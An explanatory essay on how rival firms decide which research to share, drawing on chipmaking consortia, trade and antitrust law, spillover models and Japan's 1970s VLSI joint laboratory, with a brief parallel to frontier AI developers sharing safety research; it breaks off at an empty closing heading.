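# Drawing the line between precompetitive and competitive research among rival firms

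## What precompetitive research means

People in industry call research *precompetitive* when rival companies do it together and share the results because none of them expects to win customers by holding those results alone. Research is *proprietary* when a firm keeps it to itself because its products or costs depend on having it while rivals lack it. Chipmaking involves both. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light, from the Dutch company ASML. None of the three will tell the others which light-sensitive coating it uses with the machine, how large a dose of light it gives, or how it adjusts the pattern beforehand so that the lines print correctly.

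Chip companies have argued since at least the 1970s about where shared research ends. Companies that build advanced AI models now face the same question. They might share research on safety while keeping private the research that makes their models more capable.

### How a chip is made

A chip begins as a small patch of a *wafer*, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines lay down a thin film, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, expose the coating in the pattern of the circuit (lithography), wash part of the coating away, etch the film through the gaps, and clean or polish the surface. Other steps add atoms that change how the silicon conducts. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and between them engineers measure features, films and defects on the wafer, which they call *metrology*.

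In the chip industry, a *tool* is a machine that makes or inspects chips. Chipmakers usually buy their tools from equipment suppliers. A *process recipe* is the exact sequence of steps, settings and materials a firm uses to make its chips. Two firms with identical tools can have quite different recipes, and the difference affects *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Yield matters so much because processing a wafer costs about the same whether or not the chips on it work. In an invented example, a wafer costs $10,000 to process and carries 500 chips, so each working chip costs $40 at a yield of 50% and $25 at 80%. The firm with the better recipe can undercut its rival or keep the difference as profit.

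In the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), William Spencer, a former head of Sematech (the research consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987), said that by 1985 a new chip factory cost about a billion dollars and its equipment might cost several hundred million. Companies faced a huge loss if they made a mistake in building a plant, and they lost market share if they chose not to build.

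### What a frontier AI developer makes

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its training method is its nearest equivalent to a chipmaker's process recipe. The method consists of the choice of data, the design of the model, and the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *model weights*, until its outputs improve. The comparison with chips weakens when it comes to the weights, because a rival that copies them and has enough computing power to run them has the finished model, while a rival that buys a chip still cannot make one.

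Developers also produce *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They produce safeguards too, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who may use it. *Capability research* aims to make AI models do more, or do the same things more cheaply. *Safety research* aims to keep them from causing harm, by accident or through misuse. It includes *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Capability and safety research are defined by their purpose, and a single piece of work can serve both purposes.

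### Definitions that disagree

Trade negotiators defined precompetitive work to settle which research subsidies governments could pay without inviting retaliation from other countries. Their definition, in Article 8 of the World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement (available in the US Trade Compliance Center's *WTO* collection), sorted research by stage. Fundamental research, with no industrial or commercial aim, fell outside the agreement when universities and research institutes did it independently. Governments could pay up to 75% of the cost of "industrial research", a planned search for knowledge that might lead to new or much better products and processes. They could pay up to 50% for the next stage, "pre-competitive development activity", in which a firm turns its findings into a plan, blueprint or design. This stage included "the creation of a first prototype which would not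 be capable of commercial use" and pilot projects that could not be converted to industrial or commercial use. It excluded routine changes to existing products and production lines, even if they were improvements.

Readers disagree about the limit that footnote sets. The US government's International Trade Administration, in its *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Subsidies and Countervailing Measures)*, took it to permit aid only up to the first non-commercial prototype. A commentary in IP-Watch, *US Industrial Policies, R&D, and the WTO's Definition of Non-Actionable Subsidies* (2010), took it to cover everything before a commercial prototype, including any later non-commercial prototypes. The negotiators seem to have expected such disagreements, since they ordered a review of the definitions within 18 months. Article 8 has since lapsed, as USTR, the US trade representative's office,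 confirms. It ran for five years, to the end of 1999, and would have continued only if every member had agreed to extend it.

The treaty's definition does not require firms to share their research. A single firm developing a blueprint in secret was doing "pre-competitive" work, and its government could pay half the cost.

American legislators approached the subject through antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. According to Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, Congress worried that companies were avoiding joint research because a court might find it illegal and award an injured party three times its losses. Congress responded by passing the Act. Under it, courts judge whether a joint research venture is reasonable instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and a venture that notifies the government in time risks paying only actual damages.

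The word "precompetitive" appears nowhere in the Act. Congress defined a "joint research and development venture" generously, as two or more parties doing anything from theoretical analysis to the experimental production and testing of prototypes, equipment, materials and processes. The partners may keep the results proprietary and patent them. Congress then left out certain conduct, whatever research went with it:

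- exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution that the research does not reasonably require;
- agreeing on the production or marketing of products, apart from proprietary information, such as patents and trade secrets, that comes out of the venture;
- restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of inventions made outside the venture, or restricting a partner's other research, except where the partners reasonably need this to stop someone misappropriating what they contributed or discovered.

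Wright adds, citing the conference report on the bill, that the Act does not protect a venture whose sole purpose is to prepare a product for the market. So the Act mostly distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. Two firms may build a prototype together and still fall outside the Act if they discuss what each will charge.

Congress later moved the boundary. Its 1993 amendments renamed the law the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* and extended the same protection to joint production. Rivals who exchange information about production outside the venture are still unprotected unless the venture reasonably requires the exchange. Legislators had become willing to tolerate more cooperation, though making chips was no more like research than it had been nine years earlier.

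Consortia, the bodies through which firms run joint research, have their own working definitions of precompetitive research. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which chip companies set up in 1982 to pay for university research, described its practice in its response to a US government programme's *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program* (2011). It wrote that members of a successful consortium address needs "that no one company would invest in alone". They decide by consensus which needs are precompetitive, all receive non-exclusive rights to the results, and each then develops its own products in-house. This is largely *horizontal collaboration*, joint work between firms that sell competing products.

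The Belgian research centre imec, in *Collaborative research*, gives a looser account, in which partners across the value chain share expertise and research, lowering risk and cost for all of them. It invites equipment and material suppliers to take part, which makes this *vertical collaboration*, or joint work between firms and their suppliers or customers. A chipmaker risks much less by telling a toolmaker what it needs than by telling another chipmaker. Sharing is optional even at imec, where industrial partners may pool precompetitive intellectual property or use the centre's fabrication services for their own work, according to The Republic of Agora (2024).

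### Basic research, standards, cross-licences and cartels

A great deal of precompetitive research is applied, even routine, although people often take the term to mean basic research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*, a review of American experience up to the 1990s, found that most industry-led consortia worked to a horizon of three to five years. Sematech spent considerable effort on performance standards for new manufacturing equipment, which the review calls hardly long-range research. The Semiconductor Research Corporation does refer to "precompetitive, basic research", understandably for a body that funds universities, but its nearest-term programme looks only three to five years ahead. Logar, Diaz Anadon and Narayanamurti (2014), in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, say it keeps its members satisfied partly because its research addresses industry requirements.

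A technical standard is a specification that firms agree to follow, so that one company's wafer fits another company's machine. Firms may first need research to find out which specification works, but the standard itself is a rule, and it is useful only if outsiders can adopt it. In US law, the amended Act defines standards development separately from joint ventures and calls for the organisations that do it to observe openness, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A research consortium, by contrast, can legally exclude non-members.

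Cross-licensing happens later in the life of an invention. Two firms do their research separately, obtain patents, and then give each other permission to use them. They trade finished results and may never have worked together. The Reagan administration's forerunner of the 1984 Act included provisions on patent pools, in which several firms put their patents into a shared collection, but Wright reports that the Justice Department withdrew those provisions for further study.

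Cartels are harder to separate from joint research. A cartel is an agreement among rivals to compete less, by fixing prices, dividing up territory or holding back something new. Wright describes how American carmakers ran a joint programme to develop the air pollution controls that government regulations called for. The government alleged that the partners had an incentive to delay. The programme had no deadline, and a successful device would have raised the industry's costs without increasing demand for cars. The case ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement under a court's authority, which barred the companies from conspiring to delay or obstruct the devices.

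The carmakers' case fits the ordinary notion of precompetitive research well, yet it shows a problem with that notion. No carmaker expected to win customers by being the only one with a pollution device, so sharing was easy, but none of them was in a hurry. *Cooperative R&D*, a survey of US federal policy, records the wider objection that joint research dampens the competition innovation needs. But Wright notes that, when he wrote, the Justice Department had never challenged a pure research venture free of side restrictions, which suggests that officials saw the danger mostly in the restrictions firms attach to the research.

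### Two test cases

Suppose a chipmaker builds a test chip with a new kind of transistor, and the chip works but the yield is too low for anyone to sell it. The chip is clearly precompetitive under the WTO definition. It qualifies under the 1984 Act if two or more firms build it together, unless their only aim is to get a product ready for sale. It probably fails the Semiconductor Research Corporation's test, because the firm was willing to pay for it alone. The corporation advised the government programme against funding individual companies to move beyond the precompetitive stage into early development. The prototype may also be the firm's most closely guarded secret, because it would show rivals what the firm hopes to sell in a few years, so distance from the market is a poor guide to what a firm will share.

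Suppose that one firm finds a way to detect a certain defect right after the step that causes it, and its yield rises from 50% to 80%. On the invented figures above, its cost per working chip falls from $40 to $25. Under the WTO definitions, the investigation behind the discovery looks like industrial research, which is eligible for the higher rate of subsidy, but fitting the method to an existing production line may be only a routine alteration, which the negotiators excluded. Under the 1984 Act, two firms could develop the method together, but they could exchange the cost figures that show its value only as far as the research reasonably required. The discovery is not precompetitive by a consortium's test, because one firm invested alone and is now making money from it.

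That last answer would reverse if every chipmaker faced the same defect and none could afford to develop the instrument that finds it. The members of a consortium might well then vote to pay for the instrument jointly, even though the physics of the method is the same in both cases.

### A property of the research, or an agreement among firms?

The main difficulty with the word "precompetitive" is that it sounds like a description of the research but often describes an agreement among particular firms. The Semiconductor Research Corporation comes close to saying so by letting its members choose precompetitive needs by consensus. It does not normally launch a programme until at least four members have signed up. Groundwork shared by large chipmakers was of little use to small ones. The corporation once created a membership class for small businesses but dropped it because their research was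 narrower and nearer-term and their aims did not fit those of the large members.

Signing an agreement to cooperate does not settle what companies will share, either. Spencer recalled an engineer whose company sent her to Sematech, a venture created for cooperation, with the instruction to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". He said the companies relaxed once they saw that they had all been working separately on the same problems and could save time and money by solving them together.

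Whether research is precompetitive still depends partly on its content. Firms will share a measurement of how silicon behaves, which holds in every factory, far more readily than a recipe one of them has tuned over years. But anyone who calls a field precompetitive is also predicting what its competitors will agree to share, and that prediction can be right for one set of firms and wrong for another, or become wrong when one firm pulls ahead. Whether firms agree depends largely on *appropriability*, how far a firm could have kept the gains from the research to itself, and on *spillover*, the part of the benefit that would have reached its rivals without payment anyway.

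## Why rivals share some knowledge and guard the rest

Rival firms have two separate reasons to do research together. First, they may need the same knowledge and prefer to pay for it once. Second, they may be doing too little research, because a firm whose discoveries soon reach its rivals bears the whole cost and keeps only part of the gain. If such firms set their research budgets together, they can take into account how each firm's research benefits the others. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* calls pooling results *information sharing* and setting budgets jointly *coordination*. A consortium can do either without the other, and the two have quite different effects on research.

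### Paying for the same work once

Suppose ten chipmakers each spend $5 million measuring the same property of silicon. If they instead pay one laboratory to do it and share the results, the industry spends $5 million rather than $50 million, and every firm learns just as much. Flamm and Wang point out that firms gain from this pooling even when each could have kept its own findings completely secret.

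So a fall in research spending is poor evidence that firms are learning less, which complicates attempts to measure Sematech's effect on its members' budgets. The fall may also be temporary. Flamm and Wang argue that lower costs make the industry more profitable, which attracts new firms with research budgets of their own.

### A model of research that leaks

The standard treatment of leaking research comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. They imagine two firms selling the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, so the price falls as they make more. Firm 1's cost of making one unit is

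A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the unit cost before either firm does any research, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts by which firm 1 and firm 2 each lower their own unit cost through their own research. Spillover is measured by β, which lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.8, when firm 2's research cuts its own unit cost by a dollar, firm 1's falls by 80 cents at no expense to firm 1. Each firm pays γx²/2 for its research, where γ sets how expensive research is, so doubling the cost reduction quadruples the firm's research spending.

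The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. The way to solve such a problem is to start at the end. Given the research already done, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, taking the other's output as fixed. Firm 1 then produces

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term matters most here because it gives the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. That research helps firm 1 by lowering its costs, but hurts it by making firm 2 a stronger competitor. The help outweighs the harm only if 2β − 1 is positive, meaning β is above one half.

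Now go back to the choice of research. A firm deciding alone ignores what its research does to its rival's profit. When both firms decide this way, each chooses

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that set research jointly maximise their combined profit, so each now counts the effect on the other. That adds 2β − 1 to the 2 − β in the formula, which makes 1 + β, and the result is

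x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The joint figure is larger only if 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which again means β must be above one half. In both cases the firms still compete over output and run their own laboratories, and they agree only on how much research to do.

To see the sizes involved, take a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. These values are purely illustrative.

| Spillover (β) | Who sets research | Research per firm (x) | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
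|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each firm alone | 2.63 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 12.31 |
| 0.2 | Both jointly | 1.59 | 8.10 | 12.06 | 13.23 |
| 0.8 | Each firm alone | 1.75 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | Both jointly | 3.13 | 4.38 | 9.58 | 17.36 |

When little leaks, a firm's research mostly takes business from its rival. Both firms would rather do less of it, and an agreement lets them, so their profits rise and their customers pay more. When a lot leaks, a firm on its own does a third less research than at β = 0.2, although its research is worth more to the industry. An agreement then raises research by nearly 80%, which benefits both the firms and their customers.

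Profits go up in both cases. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that cooperating firms could always make the same choices they would have made separately, so cooperation cannot leave them worse off. Firms' eagerness to cooperate is therefore very weak evidence that the public will benefit.

The model also gives a reason for stopping cooperation before it reaches the product. If the firms also set output jointly at β = 0.8, as a monopoly would, they do even more research (3.78 each) because they keep more of what it earns. But they restrict production, and the price goes back up to 11.60, higher than with no cooperation at all. When spillovers are small (β of 0.4 or less), even joint research is a mistake from the public's point of view, because firms that cooperate on nothing come closest to the socially best amount of research. The 1988 article printed the ranking for that case wrongly, and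 d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*.

### What the model leaves out

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledged that they ignored "many crucial aspects of R&D activities". One of these is duplication. Their cost formula adds the two firms' discoveries together as though the firms never found the same thing, so the model deals with coordination but barely covers the savings from paying for the same work only once.

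It also takes β as given, whereas firms that form a consortium usually mean to change it. If the two firms share everything (β = 1) but each still decides its own contribution, the formulas give research of 1.43 per firm, because each hopes to rely on the other's work. If they commit to contributions together, research rises to 4.00 per firm. Flamm and Wang report that, in the wider theoretical literature too, a joint venture with binding contributions tends to produce the most useful research of any arrangement and one with voluntary contributions the least. On this account, a consortium's rules on contributions matter as much as its rules on access to results.

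Flamm and Wang list further gaps in the models. The models have every firm in the industry joining, while only some joined Sematech. They also leave out government subsidies, which Sematech received for its first eight years, and the private projects that members run, under conditions designed to keep spillovers low, alongside the shared ones. The last omission matters a great deal here, because a line between shared and private research exists only if firms do both.

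*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do joint and separate research at the same time. In the model, the two kinds of research reinforce each other. Joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share grows with spillovers.

### Shared groundwork and private products

Flamm and Wang give a simple example of how shared research can make private research worth doing. Two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. Flamm and Wang use symbols for the costs, so the numbers here are invented.

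Suppose the preliminary projects cost $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, or $90 million in all. Company A's own project costs another $60 million and brings in $140 million. Company B's costs another $50 million and brings in $130 million. Working separately, A would spend $150 million to earn $140 million and B would spend $140 million to earn $130 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $45 million for it. A then spends $105 million in total and B spends $95 million, so each makes a profit of $35 million.

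Research spending in this industry has risen from nothing to $200 million without any spillover. Here, sharing the early work gives each company a reason to do the later work privately.

The example assumes that A's revenue stays at $140 million when B also has a product. If the two products compete for the same customers, B's arrival will cut A's sales. If that costs A more than $35 million, A would do better to refuse the deal, even though it would then make nothing. So the case for sharing groundwork is strongest when the firms will use it differently.

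### Leaky property and close rivals

Ouchi and Bolton (1988) divided intellectual property into private, public and "leaky", where leaky property is knowledge that a firm can keep to itself only for a short time. According to Dyer and Powell's summary in *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, Ouchi and Bolton would leave private property to single firms, public property to universities and government laboratories, and leaky property to groups of firms. In *The new joint R&D*, Ouchi (1989) applied the idea to process technology that many companies will eventually use in much the same way, and held that firms will develop such technology only together. That seems too strong, because in the worked example firms acting alone at β = 0.8 still did more than half as much research as they did jointly.

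Some evidence suggests that how easily knowledge leaks between firms matters in practice. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied Japanese government-sponsored consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. They compared the number of patents held by members in each consortium's target technologies with the number held by similar firms that had not joined. They used the similarity of members' patent portfolios to estimate how much members could learn from one another, and how often members met in 591 narrowly defined product markets to estimate rivalry.

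Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and when the research was more basic. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though this result was less robust. Close rivals pass much of any cost saving on to customers through lower prices, so they gain less from cutting costs. The overall benefit of joining was modest, about 5% more US patents in the comparison that controlled most strictly for differences between firms. Similarity between firms' patent portfolios is only a rough guide to how much knowledge would leak between them.

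Rivalry also affects how firms organise joint work. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* examines the contracts of 142 ventures registered under the 1984 Act and its 1993 successor. Of the 128 she could classify, 56 had hired a third party to do most of the research, and only 19 let scientists move between member firms. Direct competitors were especially likely to hire an outsider. For a typical venture, a one-standard-deviation rise in rivalry increased the chance of doing so from 47% to nearly 72%. These firms save money by paying for the research only once, but their engineers need never meet, so the firms learn little from one another.

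Majewski also found little difference in how firms organised the work between industries where patents protect inventions well, such as chemicals, and those where they protect them badly, such as electronics. This is some evidence against explaining everything by appropriability, although an industry code is a crude measure of how well a firm can protect a particular discovery. The ventures she studied may also not be typical, since only 15% of those registered had submitted their contracts.

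Rivalry remains a problem after the research is finished. Adams and Link (2017) found that partners in a sample of US government-supported ventures did their research jointly but brought products to market separately, if at all, to avoid splitting the revenue. The projects earned far less than they cost.

### Engineers who trade secrets

Rival firms sometimes share knowledge without a consortium. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) found that engineers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, routinely told competitors how to solve production problems. Ten of the eleven firms whose managers he interviewed traded this kind of know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

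The engineers were trading information, though nobody kept accounts. An engineer asked for help judged whether the information was vital to his own firm and whether the caller was likely to know something useful in future. Managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral told von Hippel that the exchange must be "reciprocal". Quanex, the one firm that refused to trade, said it had nothing to learn from the others. It made specialty steels and saw other specialty producers, who kept their methods secret, as its real competitors. Von Hippel had included Quanex in his study because other firms named it as an exception.

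He explained the pattern with a small model. R is the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and ΔR is the extra profit from keeping it from that partner. Two firms each start with one piece of equal value. If both share, each earns 2R. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. If only one shares, it earns R and the other earns 2R + ΔR.

Suppose two rival firms each hold different know-how, worth 10 to any firm that has it (R) and an extra 4 to a firm that alone has it (ΔR). If both share, each gets 20, and if both keep their know-how secret, each gets 14. A firm that takes its rival's know-how without sharing its own gets 24 and leaves the rival with 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating gives the highest payoff in any single exchange, but firms that expect to deal with each other repeatedly do better by sharing. If ΔR rises to 15, secrecy gives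 each firm 25 while sharing still gives 20, so they have no reason to trade. Sharing is better than secrecy for both firms only when ΔR is less than R.

Von Hippel argued that most know-how is worth sharing, because a competent rival could work it out with some time and money. Aerospace engineers told him that they swapped information freely until a big government contract came up, stopped while firms were competing for it, and started again afterwards. The know-how stayed the same, but during the competition a rival had no time to reinvent it, so the extra profit from keeping it exclusive (ΔR) rose sharply for a few months.

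The explanation is persuasive, but von Hippel acknowledged that he had only anecdotes to test it with. Nobody measured R or ΔR at any of these firms. The model also covers only small trades. When know-how is valuable enough to justify a contract, firms tend to license or sell it. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, treat this as another form of cooperation, which takes place after the research is done.

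### Four tests

These models and cases suggest four questions to ask about any piece of research that rivals might share.

1. *How far is it from a product?* If each firm still has a lot of its own work to do before it can sell anything, as companies A and B did, sharing the groundwork leaves it something to compete with.
2. *Could one firm keep the gains?* This is the test of appropriability. A firm gives up little by sharing what its rivals would soon learn or work out anyway.
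3. *Do the rivals depend on a common supplier?* A supplier that improves its machine will normally want to sell the improved version to everyone, so no single customer can expect to keep the advantage for long.
4. *Would one firm's failure hurt the others?* Where firms are exposed to a shared loss, each has a reason to help its rivals avoid it.

The first two questions overlap. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that generic, precompetitive research leaks more than specific development work because it is harder to appropriate. They add that how much leaks (β) also depends on how the partners organise their work and on the product, since firms can more easily apply a rival's discovery to a standardised good. The two questions can therefore have different answers, as they might for a secret prototype chip that is still years from sale.

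Evidence from both chips and steel suggests that suppliers affect what rivals share. Sematech, the chip consortium, put growing effort into equipment that its members bought from outside suppliers. At steel minimills, suppliers' technicians visited many plants, spotted any modification to a machine and spread the news. Dyer and Powell interviewed participants in 18 government-supported ventures in the car industry, who suggested that ventures without direct competitors succeeded more often. Dyer and Powell called their findings suggestive, and thought that ventures between competitors might turn out either very well or very badly.

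As an example of shared losses, von Hippel mentions chemical companies that exchanged proprietary information about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic chemical. The argument for sharing AI safety research relies heavily on this fourth test, which needs some care because firms facing the same loss may also agree to do nothing about it. The US government saw that danger in the carmakers' joint pollution programme.

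### When the tests disagree

Two inventions from the minimills show how the tests can conflict. One firm was trying out a flatter furnace roof than its competitors used, which it expected to speed up loading. Another had found a way to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, about half the 1981 cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod.

The roof shape and the rolling method were both improvements to working plants, so by distance from a product they belong on the private side. The shared-loss test gives no reason to disclose either, because a rival's failure to adopt it would not have hurt the inventor. But visitors on a plant tour could probably see the shape of a roof, and an equipment supplier would certainly notice it, so the appropriability and supplier tests both favour sharing it. By contrast, the inventor of the rolling method,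 though generally open with other firms, kept it secret for several years.

Appropriability is the better guide in these cases. The minimills traded a great deal of know-how already in use on the factory floor, though the distance test alone suggests they would guard it. The rolling method was valuable because only its owner had it, so by von Hippel's reasoning the owner should have kept it secret. But production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the firm's sales department.

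## Basic process science in Japan's joint chip laboratory

In 1976, five Japanese computer makers that were fierce rivals (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) sent engineers to work in a single laboratory. It was part of a four-year national project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting hundreds of thousands of components or more on one chip. The laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, tried to keep the shared work well away from anything the companies would sell, so the project is a good trial of the distance test.

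The project was a response to IBM. By 1975 Japanese companies had heard that IBM planned to build computers around 1980 with memory chips holding a million bits, or one megabit. They had only just finished developing 4-kilobit chips and were starting on 16-kilobit ones. According to Okuyama's *半導体の歴史*, a serial history of semiconductors, they would have reached one megabit in 1988 at the usual three years per generation.

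The companies did not ask for a joint laboratory. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party pressed for one, and the companies accepted it to get the subsidies, according to Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, a study based on interviews and the project's internal records. (He is not the co-author of the patent study described earlier.)

*超LSI国家プロジェクト*, Tanimitsu's history of the project, describes the bargaining that followed. The companies wanted a small laboratory that did only basic research and a target of 64 to 128 kilobit chips, which they expected to make soon. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a large laboratory and a target of one to two megabits, because it thought public money should go to riskier work that would produce results in five to ten years. The project adopted MITI's target but kept the laboratory small,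 although Tanimitsu says the ministry largely got its way.

### The "fundamental and common" rule

Tarui came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's electronics research institute. From October 1975 he chaired the committee that chose the research themes, and he found that the companies' managers feared their know-how would leak. In his memoir of the laboratory, *超ＬＳＩ共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み* (Tarui, 2020), he recalls a proposal to buy expensive imported machines and meet occasionally to evaluate them, which he doubted counted as research.

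A later instalment of Okuyama's history (2011) explains that the managers were holding back process settings and machines their companies had developed in-house. They hoped the subsidy would buy equipment they had been unable to afford, so that their engineers could take the test results back to their companies. Many worried more about losing to a Japanese rival than about IBM's technology.

Tarui proposed that the joint laboratory work only on themes that were "fundamental and common". Engineers could work on a fundamental theme without bringing much of their employers' existing know-how, and every company could use the results of a common one. The managers agreed, and Tarui divided the project's six fields as follows.

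| Field | Joint laboratory | Company laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Microfabrication (forming very fine patterns) | All | None |
| Silicon crystal | All | None |
| Processing | Basic part | Applied part |
| Testing | Basic part | Applied part |
| Devices | Basic part | Applied part |
| Design | None | All |

Microfabrication research focused mainly on electron-beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with electrons instead of printing them with light. The crystal researchers studied defects in silicon wafers and the warping that throws a pattern out of focus. Tarui left design out because it was closest to the product, and someone from one of the manufacturers later thanked him for it.

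Chip factories need wafers and lithography machines every day, though, and neither is further from the finished chip than etching is. The research on them was far from a product mainly because it was meant for chips several generations ahead. Wafers also pass the supplier test. Tanimitsu notes that chipmakers bought them from silicon companies, and that crystals were the only field in which they had no research departments of their own. It is therefore unclear from this project whether the companies shared crystal research because it was far from a product or because they all depended on the same suppliers.

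### Who received the money and staff

The project cost about 70 billion yen over four years, or $288 million at the exchange rate Sakakibara used. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, puts the government's share at 29 billion yen. Sakakibara rounds it to 30 billion, or 43%, and describes it as interest-free loans that the companies had to repay. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, says the companies matched the government's 30 billion, but that would total only 60 billion, which does not fit the other accounts.

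According to Tarui, the joint laboratory received only a little over 10% of this money, or somewhat more than 7 billion yen. Most of the rest went to two sets of company laboratories, one run by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba. Even if the government had paid for the whole joint laboratory, roughly three quarters of the government's money would still have gone to the companies.

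Staff were divided similarly. Tanimitsu, using the project's official history, counts 54 people in the joint laboratory and 251 in the company laboratories in the first year. By the end, the joint laboratory had 100 people and the company laboratories had 770, so the joint laboratory's share had fallen from 18% to 11%. Sakakibara found that the company laboratories were scattered among the firms' own sites and exchanged little information, even within each group.

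Tarui called the joint laboratory a "shield" for the company laboratories. In 1977 the organisers of an electronics conference in Washington invited him to speak about it. He told the project's managers that he could describe the laboratory's work without revealing how anyone made chips, because the practical work was going on elsewhere. They refused permission, so he spoke about published Japanese research instead.

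### How the rivals worked together

The companies argued for about half a year over where to put the laboratory. According to Sigurdson, they settled on rented space at NEC's central research laboratories, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain nothing from being nearby.

Every company wanted to work on lithography. Tarui created three lithography teams and chose their leaders from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, based on each company's record with electron-beam machines. A Mitsubishi engineer led the processing team and an NEC engineer led testing and devices. The government's Electrotechnical Laboratory supplied the leader of the crystal team. It also brought experience from building an electron-beam machine with the instrument maker JEOL in 1967 and patenting a way to line up successive patterns on a wafer.

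The lithography teams were only partly mixed. Hitachi's team had eight people from Hitachi and two from each of two other companies. Okuyama says the outsiders came from Fujitsu and Toshiba. Tarui remembers adding people from the companies that had failed to win a lithography team, which would mean Mitsubishi and NEC. Tarui's version better fits his stated aim of getting information from all three teams to every company. The crystal team drew its members more evenly from the five firms.

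Each lithography team built its own kind of electron-beam machine, starting from technology its leader's company already had. Toshiba, for example, had finished an experimental machine in January 1976, months before the joint laboratory opened. The companies or their suppliers also did much of the construction. So the staff mixed least in the field where the companies had the most know-how to protect.

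Managers within one company could disagree about how much to share. At a party in May 1976 celebrating the project's founding, NEC's president, Koji Kobayashi, told Tarui that he would open up the company's know-how. Its department managers were less willing. Tarui did not repeat the remark for ten years because he feared embarrassing them and their president.

The engineers were cold towards one another at first. Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official who managed the project, said that disputes over research themes looked like quarrels. His main remedy was to drink with the researchers as often as he could. Teams opened their rooms to each other every Saturday, and about 40 people attended internal meetings once or twice a month. Tarui's planners also chose some problems that affected all six teams, such as wafer warping. The companies continued to evaluate their own engineers, and Sakakibara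 thinks this freed the engineers to speak frankly in the laboratory. *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, another page from the museum, records that Tarui compared the researchers to alumni who had eaten from the same rice cooker.

### Patents, wafers and machines

The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory, even though it had only about a tenth of the money and staff. Patent counts probably overstate the joint laboratory's contribution, because the company laboratories did most of the work on process recipes, which a company can keep secret instead of patenting.

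Patents give some idea of how closely the rivals worked together. Only 16% of the applications named inventors from different companies, while 58% had a single applicant. Tarui admitted that 16% might look low but thought it showed significant interaction. Patents would also not show anything engineers learned from a rival without inventing something together.

The crystal researchers collected the five companies' requirements, ordered wafers rather than making silicon themselves, jointly tested them and told the wafer makers what they had found. A wafer maker could then design one product for several customers instead of guessing what each wanted. The researchers also traced defects that appeared during heating to carbon and oxygen in the silicon.

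The lithography teams completed three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) or less. The planners had expected chipmakers to need such machines in their factories in the 1980s, but optical lithography kept improving, and chipmakers went on printing wafers with light. Electron-beam machines were used instead to make the masks that hold the pattern for optical printing.

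The laboratory had also ordered optical machines called *steppers*, which print a pattern on one part of a wafer at a time, from Nikon and Canon. These proved more important for mass production, and Tarui says the two companies supplied most of the world's steppers in the 1980s. Neither was a member of the project. Sigurdson reports that the project paid them for equipment and services but kept them out of its discussions and withheld its results, so that outsiders would not profit unfairly. Nikon and Canon still learned enough from the orders to build a business, and could then sell steppers to the members' competitors.

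Sakakibara reports that foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. The new steppers can explain little of this fall, since Nikon introduced its stepper only in 1980 and Canon in 1983. By one estimate, the project itself spent between a quarter and a third of its money on American equipment.

### Did the joint laboratory matter?

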